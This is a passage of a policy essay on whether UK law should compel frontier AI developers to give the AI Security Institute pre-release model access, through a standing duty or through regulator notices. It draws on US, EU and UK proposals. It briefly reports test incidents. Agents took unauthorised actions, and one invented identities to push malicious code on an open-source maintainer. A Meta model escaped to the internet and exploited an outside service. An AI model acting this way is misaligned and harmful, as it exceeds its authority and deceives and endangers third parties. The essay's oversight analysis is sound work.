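# Standing duties or case-by-case notices: two ways to compel pre-release access to frontier AI models in the UK

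## How the UK gets early access to AI models today

In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer examines an AI model before customers or the public can use it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this in the UK for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. AISI needs the developers' agreement because no UK law obliges a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to hand over a model early. The government rejected calls for such a law in early December 2026.

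Parliament could write such a law in two ways. It could impose a standing duty on every developer in scope, such as those whose models pass a threshold of computing power. A planned release would trigger this duty without any request from a regulator. Alternatively, Parliament could let a regulator decide when to issue an access notice, a formal legal demand that binds only the developer it names.

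### What AISI tests, and why it wants models early

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set its remit, gave it the task of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI and four areas to evaluate. It was to measure how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime or build a weapon, and to study effects on society such as manipulation and bias. It was also to test the safeguards around models by attacking them, and to look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Under this remit, AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer can release a model whatever AISI finds.

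The AI Security Institute (AISI) can have several levels of access to a model. The lowest is the access any customer has. The *Fourth progress report* records that in April 2024 AISI tested publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomy risks. Access to a model some time before launch is more useful, and access with some of the model's protections switched off is more useful still. These protections include classifiers, which are filters that catch requests for help with hacking and similar tasks. A tester who sees only the filtered version learns much more about the filter than about the model underneath.

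eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 without the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web connection. Some ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and others on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and those running on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The figures are a poor guide to everyday risk because ordinary customers do not use the models under these conditions, but a tester with only a customer's account could not have run the experiment.

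Early access matters because developers can fix a model's problems before anyone uses it. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the purpose of government testing is to work with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. There is some evidence that this works. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Early testing matters more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall the copies.

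The government does not consider a company's own tests a substitute for government testing. Ministers noted in 2023 that outsiders could not verify the results of tests that AI companies ran on their own models, and that tests related to national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

### From Bletchley to the autumn of 2026

Early access began with a voluntary agreement on pre-deployment testing, which developers made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns in 2024 about Politico reports that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before deployment. The results AISI published that spring came from models already on the market. This is consistent with the reports but doesn't prove them, since AISI may have tested other models privately.

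The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding regulation on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that, in office, Labour told the committee it would shortly consult on legislation and would place AISI on a statutory footing. The institute's name changed from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, but Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, reports that the government has still not introduced legislation of the kind it promised. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power at the time of the briefing.

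By the summer of 2026 the voluntary system seemed to be working fairly well. According to eWEEK, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The minister's list did not include Meta, which disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and exploited a vulnerability in an outside service.

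The serious interruption came from the US government, after a warning in June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Anthropic revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that month over a directive from the US Commerce Department, and OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model. Neither episode was about AISI, but both were signs of how far the US government could decide who got a frontier model and when.

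On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

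The official's account is hard to reconcile with what Narayan told Parliament in July. Perhaps American reviewers had always gone first but had finished in time for AISI to review models before launch. In September, if the reports are right, the launch came before AISI's review.

The hold lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government had been working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. This work included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the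 United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan added that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

That was good news for AISI, but its scope was limited. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name any of the three models that those two companies had launched in September, or say whether Google had already released Argon. If AISI had in fact gone without the September models, its access returned 19 days after their launch, so it could still test them, but no longer before release. Nobody can plan with much confidence around an arrangement that needs a royal gathering and a round of diplomacy in New York to sustain it.

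### The government's case against a law

Through the summer and autumn, ministers declined to rule a law in or out. In July, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the approach. In September, a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October, the minister said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which also mentioned possible AI additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

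Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was much firmer on 6 December. In an interview on BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, he rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that no single country can legislate for the most advanced models on its own, because they appear first in the United States and later in China. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

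Reynolds added that Britain still needs those models, partly to deal with the security problems that increasingly capable AI creates. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying in the interview that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it led to the country losing access to them.

The government's alternative is an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which it wants to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will seek agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the ability to bring in protections before the negotiations end. Those protections could still include a statutory testing requirement, but no minister has proposed one.

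The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, argued for something close to the opposite. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, she called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety assessments of aircraft and medicines. MPs had pressed the point in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

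The main reply to Reynolds is that developers can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no power to compel anyone and conclude that it can no longer take its privileged position for granted. The September hold is the best evidence for this view. One request from a third party was apparently enough to cause it, no British law provoked it, and the companies broke no rule by complying.

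Reynolds and his critics are partly talking about different kinds of access. Reynolds worries that British businesses and public services will lose the use of frontier models, while his critics worry that AISI will lose the chance to test them before release. The White House request, as reported, affected only AISI. It shows that the absence of a law does not protect AISI's access, but it doesn't show whether a law would drive products out of the British market.

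Reynolds's answer to the second question is a prediction about how developers would behave, and it is open to doubt. Three of the leading companies already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so it would be odd for them to give up British customers to avoid a duty to do roughly what they do now. Leaving would make more sense if the law demanded much more than they currently give, or if the US government objected. His point about the limits of one country's reach also seems to apply more strongly to a law meant to slow AI development than to one that only gives testers access.

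### What compulsion would add to goodwill

A legal power could penalise companies that skip a test, which today risk some embarrassment and a cooler relationship with AISI. It could also cover developers that have never volunteered, and set terms that AISI must now negotiate, such as how early access begins and whether the safeguards are on or off. The July results suggest that it also matters a great deal whether a test covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and a network connection, a question eWEEK raises.

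A developer might even find a legal obligation convenient. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had a request from their own government and only a voluntary understanding with the British. With a UK statute in force, they could have told the White House that the law left them no choice. But Washington could turn its request into an order, and the companies would then face incompatible demands from two governments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that developers headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Britain's practical leverage over them would be their wish to sell to British customers, and this is where Reynolds expects a law to backfire.

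A right of access would not include a power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee treats the lack of that power as a separate gap, and Parliament could fill either gap without filling the other.

A standing duty would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to give access to all three models before 22 September, whether or not anyone in London knew they were coming. With a notice power, a regulator would first have had to find out about the models, then decide whether to serve a legal demand on two American companies while the White House was asking them to do the opposite.

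## What a standing duty to give access requires

Whether a standing duty would have given AISI access to those three models in time depends on how the duty is worded. If it said only that developers must give access before release, a company's lawyers could interpret it in many ways. The law has to specify which developers are in scope, what event triggers the obligation, what a developer must provide, how long access lasts, and what happens if the regulator doesn't use that access.

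The most detailed proposals come from the United States, where two leading developers, the White House and several members of Congress put them forward between June and October 2026. Few would create an access duty in the strict sense, but together they contain much of the drafting that a British law would need.

### The five terms of a duty

Whether a developer is covered usually depends on computing power, money or both. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed in June to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run). They would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, sets its computing threshold ten times higher,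 at 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size. This timing matters because a duty that applied only once a company launched a model would come too late for pre-release access.

The natural trigger is a planned release, but the law then has to define release. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it. Without such an exception, giving a model to AISI could count as releasing it.

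Products also change after launch, so the trigger needs to cover some updates. Anthropic would require new public documentation when a developer deploys a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous area, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. An access duty could use both tests. The second would cover a company that relaunched much the same model with weaker filters.

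The law must also describe what the developer hands over. If it required only "access", an ordinary customer account might satisfy it. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would also receive unredacted copies of the developer's latest risk report and its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. If a model's protections have been reduced or removed, Anthropic expects anyone who receives it to guard it as carefully as the danger warrants. A duty to provide such versions would therefore create work for AISI's security staff too.

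The law can set a minimum period of access before release and separately decide whether the tester keeps access afterwards. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks for 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). For models launched on 22 September, a binding 30-day rule would have required access by 23 August, a month before Politico reported the White House's request to keep them from AISI.

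Drafters can easily forget to specify what happens if the regulator fails to act, because they don't expect it to fail. But the effect of inaction can turn a duty to give access into a requirement for permission.

### Access, testing and approval

People who call for mandatory testing often mean several obligations at once. A duty to give access requires the developer to hand over the model by a certain date. A duty to test requires the regulator to examine what it receives. An approval requirement forbids the developer from releasing the model until the regulator consents.

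A law can require developers to give access to a model without requiring anyone to test it or restricting its release. Suppose an Act required every in-scope developer to give AISI a working model 30 days before launch, and did nothing else. AISI could test the model thoroughly, run one quick check or leave it untouched. The developer could legally launch after 30 days even if AISI had found the model dangerous, because its only duty under the Act would be to give access.

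If Parliament added a duty for AISI to test models, someone could ask a court to rule that AISI had failed to do so, but the developer could still launch on time. Developers would need AISI's approval before launch only if Parliament also required it.

An approval requirement also differs from a power to block in what happens when the regulator is overworked. If models need approval before they go on the market, every release waits until the regulator gets to it, whereas a regulator that only has a power to block lets through every model it doesn't get to.

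### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law dated 2 June, would require access and testing but not government approval. OpenAI wants Congress to require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes, but OpenAI says CAISI's role should not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response.

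Two conditions would limit the duty. It would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, though OpenAI does not propose a test for this. If CAISI then missed the statutory deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test that cannot stop a launch, but its design is coherent and shows that a leading developer can accept compulsory government testing as long as the government has no veto. The design's weakness is that it leaves much unspecified. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that OpenAI does not define the threshold for coverage or "severe risk", a term that several of its provisions depend on. OpenAI also doesn't say how many days the evaluation would take. Of the five terms, it specifies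 only the trigger and the consequence of inaction with any precision.

Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's proposals, published eight days later, and describes them as letting government "block or reverse" deployments that fail a test. The *Advanced AI Framework* itself is more tentative. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and lists "possible approaches". An agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict a model already in use.

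The agency would not need to have tested the model itself. The main access duty Anthropic proposes is to private evaluators. Each covered developer would have to start engaging at least one of them regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which the developer would publish at least every six months. Much of the outside scrutiny would therefore happen on a schedule, and a developer could apparently launch a model between reviews before any outsider had examined it. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the private evaluators' job, or even replace them.

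Under one of the limits that Anthropic suggests, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and not on its own assessment of the danger. It could restrict a model it had never seen, yet could do nothing about a model it had examined if it alone concluded that the model was dangerous. Anthropic would give government more power over a release than OpenAI would, but less opportunity to examine the model itself beforehand.

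### The White House and Congress

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June contains none of the three obligations. He had called off a similar order on 21 May over concerns that it would harm American competitiveness. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the signed order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Developers can choose whether to submit their most advanced models for review.

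Even as a request, the order is vague. Lawyers writing for WSGR Data Advisor noted that it sets no response timelines or defined standard for deciding which models it covers, and that agencies will share their results with developers only "as appropriate". SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted the civilian CAISI to do this. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it fills the gaps.

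Calling relations between the government and the developers "voluntary" is also generous. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a Commerce Department directive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) portrays an administration moving towards "ever more drastic levers of state power". Without a statutory duty, American developers still faced compulsion, but had no published rules about when it would come.

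In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft gave CAISI the job of testing frontier systems and authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Large developers would also have had to hire private verifiers, licensed by CAISI, to assess how well they were controlling catastrophic risks.

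The pair introduced one part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill omits OpenAI's central idea. It would require developers above certain sizes to register, publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, and the very largest to retain a licensed verifier. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists no duty to give the government a model before release. It does list a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days under a final order, renewable on a fresh finding. To make these findings, the Secretary might have to rely entirely on what the developer and its verifier had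 reported.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems.

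Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September. The main dispute was over who would run the tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed "continuous" testing by government and third parties. Her plan had no legislative text either (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). At that date, American developers had no federal statutory duty of the kind OpenAI had proposed in June.

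### A developer just below the threshold

A company that trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 95% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would not owe access to it under a duty with that threshold, even if the model were better at hacking than some larger rival. If the company then spent another 6 × 10²⁴ operations on fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶, because the bill adds later training to the original run. The company would then owe access to the updated model, even though the original might be almost as capable.

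The original model meets Anthropic's computing threshold, so the financial test would decide whether its developer is covered. A company with AI revenue of $400 million and research spending of $900 million a year would not be covered. A start-up with no revenue that spent $2 billion a year would be, because high spending alone satisfies the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same start-up would have to publish a transparency report but would be exempt from the audit and registration duties, however large its models, because the Act's "large" tier requires more than $50 million of revenue over three years as well as $1 billion of spending.

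These results follow from having a standing duty at all, though they look arbitrary. The law binds everyone above the threshold, and below it the regulator can only ask for access, as AISI does now. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones.

Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, since the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. That would be fairer to the company in the example, but in practice the developer would have to test its own model to find out whether it crossed the threshold, and the results would determine whether the government could run any tests. A computing threshold is cruder, but a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it.

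### A regulator that lets the deadline pass

Suppose the law gives the regulator 30 days and a developer delivers its model on 1 March. By 31 March the regulator has finished its cyber tests but has not started the biological ones.

Under OpenAI's rule, the developer may launch that day because it has fully performed its duty, even though the public knows no more about the biological risk than it did in February. Khan concludes that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so a staff shortage could quietly reduce it to a waiting period. As a separate incentive, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies should not use frontier systems that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation. The developer in the example could then sell to the public on 31 March, but perhaps not to the Pentagon.

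The opposite rule would keep the model off the market until the regulator finished. This would be an approval requirement, whatever the Act called it. It might be worse than an explicit one, because the regulator could stop a release by doing nothing, without giving reasons or making any decision the developer could challenge.

A more sensible rule for a law that is only about access would let the launch go ahead but require the developer to keep giving access afterwards, so that the regulator could finish its work in April. If the biological tests then revealed a problem, a developer that ran the model on its own servers could add safeguards or withdraw it. It would be too late to do either with an open-weight model, so Parliament could reasonably set a longer minimum period for such models.

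The law also needs to specify when the 30 days begin. OpenAI would excuse the developer if CAISI missed its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". If "other constraints" included a faulty connection or missing documents, a developer could shorten the testing of its model by failing to cooperate. The 30 days should start when the regulator has everything the law requires, and pause if the developer withdraws any of it.

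### Does a duty reach everyone?

The main argument for writing a standing duty into law is that it also covers models the regulator doesn't know about. A regulator that relies on case-by-case notices can only demand access to models it knows about, and it will miss some.

The claim that a regulator will miss some models is less convincing if it means overlooking companies, because there are few to track. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and the Reuters report that Stan summarises named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with the most advanced models. AISI already knew of Meta, so unfamiliarity with the company would not explain any lack of early access to its models over the summer.

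Timing is a better reason to worry. Companies often keep launch dates private and sometimes change them at short notice. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on one day in September. A regulator could know both companies well and still ask for access a week too late. The list of leading companies may also grow, and the regulator would be most likely to overlook a new entrant with no history of working with AISI.

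A standing duty also depends partly on what the regulator knows. The law may define who is covered, but each developer applies the definition to itself, using figures for computing power and spending that outsiders often cannot see. AISI will not hear from a company that wrongly decides it is out of scope. The FRONTIER Act's public register would help a little, although it too depends on companies coming forward.

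A standing duty makes the developer bear the risk that the regulator doesn't know about a model. If the law works by notice, a developer that receives no notice can legally launch a model without telling the regulator. Under a standing duty, the same launch would break the law, and would itself be public evidence of the breach. The regulator would find out too late to test that model before release, but the prospect of a penalty gives the company a reason to come forward next time.

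That works only if the penalty is large enough to deter companies. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum is $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost up to $30 million, or 0.6% of the three-year revenue of the smallest company in the bill's top tier. A company racing to launch might well pay it. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, which would be harder to ignore, at least for a company with a business in Britain to lose. A foreign company with no British sales or staff could ignore either kind of penalty.

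If every developer complied, the regulator would have access to more models than it wanted to test. Unless the law also required the regulator to test them all, it could set most aside and concentrate on the few that worried it. It would still be choosing between developers, but it would already have access to their models, and a developer could not avoid giving access by going unnoticed.

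## What a power to demand access by notice allows

With a notice power, the regulator has to choose which developers to demand access from before it has seen their models. Parliament would limit what the regulator could demand and from what kind of company. Within those limits, the regulator would decide the details each time it served an access notice.

### What the regulator decides

Acts that create such powers usually provide that a regulator "may" serve a notice, so it can also decide not to. If a regulator heard of an alarming new model but its testers were busy, or the developer had promised to cooperate, it could normally decide against serving a notice without breaking the law.

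If the regulator does act, it chooses which company receives a notice. In September, a regulator worried mainly about hacking might have served a notice on Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5 and none on OpenAI. Public law would limit the regulator's reasons for singling out a company, but the regulator would not have to treat every developer alike.

The regulator also chooses when to send a notice. Depending on the statute, that could be during training, a week before launch or a year after it. The power gives pre-release access only if the statute lets the regulator use it on unreleased models. Drafters cannot take this for granted, as the European example below shows.

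The notice would also specify the access required. A standing duty has to describe that access in terms that fit every model in scope, whereas the regulator can write a notice for one model. AISI's July tests needed models without their cyber classifiers, but for a model whose main danger was biological, a notice could ask the developer to remove only the biological classifiers, for ten days, on the developer's own servers. This would reduce both what the developer has to hand over and what AISI has to protect.

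### Conditions Parliament can attach

Parliament can require the regulator to suspect a breach before it demands access. Under the Competition Act 1998, the Competition and Markets Authority can demand documents only as part of an investigation, which it can open only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Data Protection Act 2018 sets no such threshold for assessment notices, which require an organisation to let the data protection regulator examine how it handles personal data.

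Requiring suspicion works for investigating things that have already happened, but before a launch the regulator would often have no evidence that a particular model was dangerous, because it would need the tests to get any. Parliament could instead require only reasonable grounds to think that a model might have dangerous capabilities, and general trends might then be enough. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably finish have doubled in length every five months since late 2024, with most recent models well above the trend. On those figures, a regulator could expect a new model to manage tasks at least twice as long as those a model released five months earlier could manage. That is a legitimate reason to test the new model, but it applies to every frontier developer,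 so a threshold this low would do little to help the regulator choose which developers to test.

A second condition is that the regulator must explain in the notice why it wants access to the model. This gives the developer something to challenge and makes the regulator think before it acts. But if an employee had warned the regulator about the model, a full explanation might identify that person to the employer. Parliament could let the regulator give brief reasons in the notice and the full ones to a court.

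Parliament can also make the regulator consult first. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain an expert's report, send a platform a warning notice and let it argue its case before ordering it to use particular technology against terrorist or child abuse content.

Consultation takes time, which matters more before a launch than after. If a developer has 14 days to respond to a draft notice and another 14 to set up access, and the testers need 30 days, the regulator must send the draft at least 58 days before launch. For the models released on 22 September, it would have had to send the drafts by 26 July.

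An appeal could take longer still. Under the Data Protection Act, a developer that appeals against an ordinary assessment notice need not comply until the tribunal decides, although the regulator can shorten the process in urgent cases. If access notices worked the same way and nothing stopped the launch in the meantime, a developer could appeal, release the model and lose the case months later with little consequence. To prevent this, Parliament would have to make access notices take effect despite an appeal, or forbid the launch until the appeal was over. The second option would come close to an approval requirement.

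### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The closest existing power is in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The power has applied since 2 August 2026 and belongs to the European Commission, which acts largely through its AI Office.

Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company has properly tested a model for its ability to help hackers. It would normally start with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act already obliges the company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect or incomplete answer. The AI Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand.

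If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then request access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or through other appropriate technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

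The AI Office can evaluate models "with systemic risk" to investigate risks at the level of the whole Union, without first sending an Article 91 request. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category, so the category would cover practically every frontier model. Article 92 mentions "in particular" cases in which the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has issued a formal alert, which leaves room for evaluations without one. The Commission therefore doesn't need to suspect a frontier developer of breaking the law, but it has to consult the board and give its reasons.

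A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much better deterrent than the $30 million it could be fined for a 30-day violation under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

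The Act is less clear about what "access" includes. Article 92 does not mention the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or versions of the model with the safeguards switched off. The Commission could argue that "appropriate technical means" covers both, but a developer could reply that neither is appropriate when an API would be enough.

Timing is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the power. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Its definition of such a model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate provision excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. Article 92 does not expressly let the Commission demand a model that has finished training but not yet launched, and a company that refused would have a good case.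 The Commission could argue that such a model is hardly a prototype, and that the Act's preamble expects developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them before they first go on the market.

The relevant market is also the European one. If a developer launched a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June, Americans could use it for three months before the Commission had a clear right to test it.

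Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may not hear about the first one unless it leads to a fine. A British Act that copied the article's wording would not give AISI a secure right to access a model before release. To provide one, Parliament would have to state that an access notice can cover a model not yet on the market and define the point in development at which the power begins.

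### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 26 October 2026 the House of Lords added a government clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the UK's cyber security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, and for some of the technology companies that support them. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill would give a regulated organisation 24 hours to send a first notification of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Data centre operators and some other technology providers would also have to warn customers who were likely to have been harmed by the incident.

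Before October, it was unclear whether the bill applied to AI. In the amendments Parliament published for the Lords committee stage, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. They meant the amendment to make ministers explain whether the definition already included large language models and agents.

Several incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI gave ministers a reason to return to the subject after the summer. Agents had worked on a task for hours or days with little supervision and done things their operators had not anticipated. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could help organisations to report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk and learn from AI incidents. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's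 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, argues that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On this reading, if an energy company used a developer's model, or built something on an open-weight one, the bill could treat the developer as a critical supplier to an essential service. Smith also objects that the government introduced the powers at the last substantive stage for amendments,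 which left Parliament about a day to examine them.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause can have a narrow purpose and still give ministers wide powers to pursue it. This one leaves much of the detail to regulations that ministers have yet to make. Until they do, developers cannot know whether the clause covers them or how intrusive an inspection would be. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, because Parliament scrutinises secondary legislation less than it does Acts.

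Even on Smith's reading, the clause is poorly suited to pre-release access. It applies to a developer through an essential service's use of its model, and an unreleased model normally has no such users. The government's stated aim is to learn from incidents, and most incidents will involve models already in use. A planned launch does not trigger the clause, though it would trigger a standing duty, and ministers have not presented the clause as a way to give AISI early access to models.

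A cyber security law might apply to an unreleased model in a few unusual cases. A developer might give a water company a preview of a model months before launch. An agent under test might break into a British data centre, and the government could then investigate an incident caused by an unreleased model. The law's reach would also depend on whether the eventual regulations apply to a model or to its developer. If supplying one model to the electricity grid made a company subject to inspection generally, a regulator might try to examine its next model too. Using the law to test frontier models regularly would require an ambitious reading that a court might not accept.

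The bill was not yet law when Reynolds rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

### Models the regulator has not heard of

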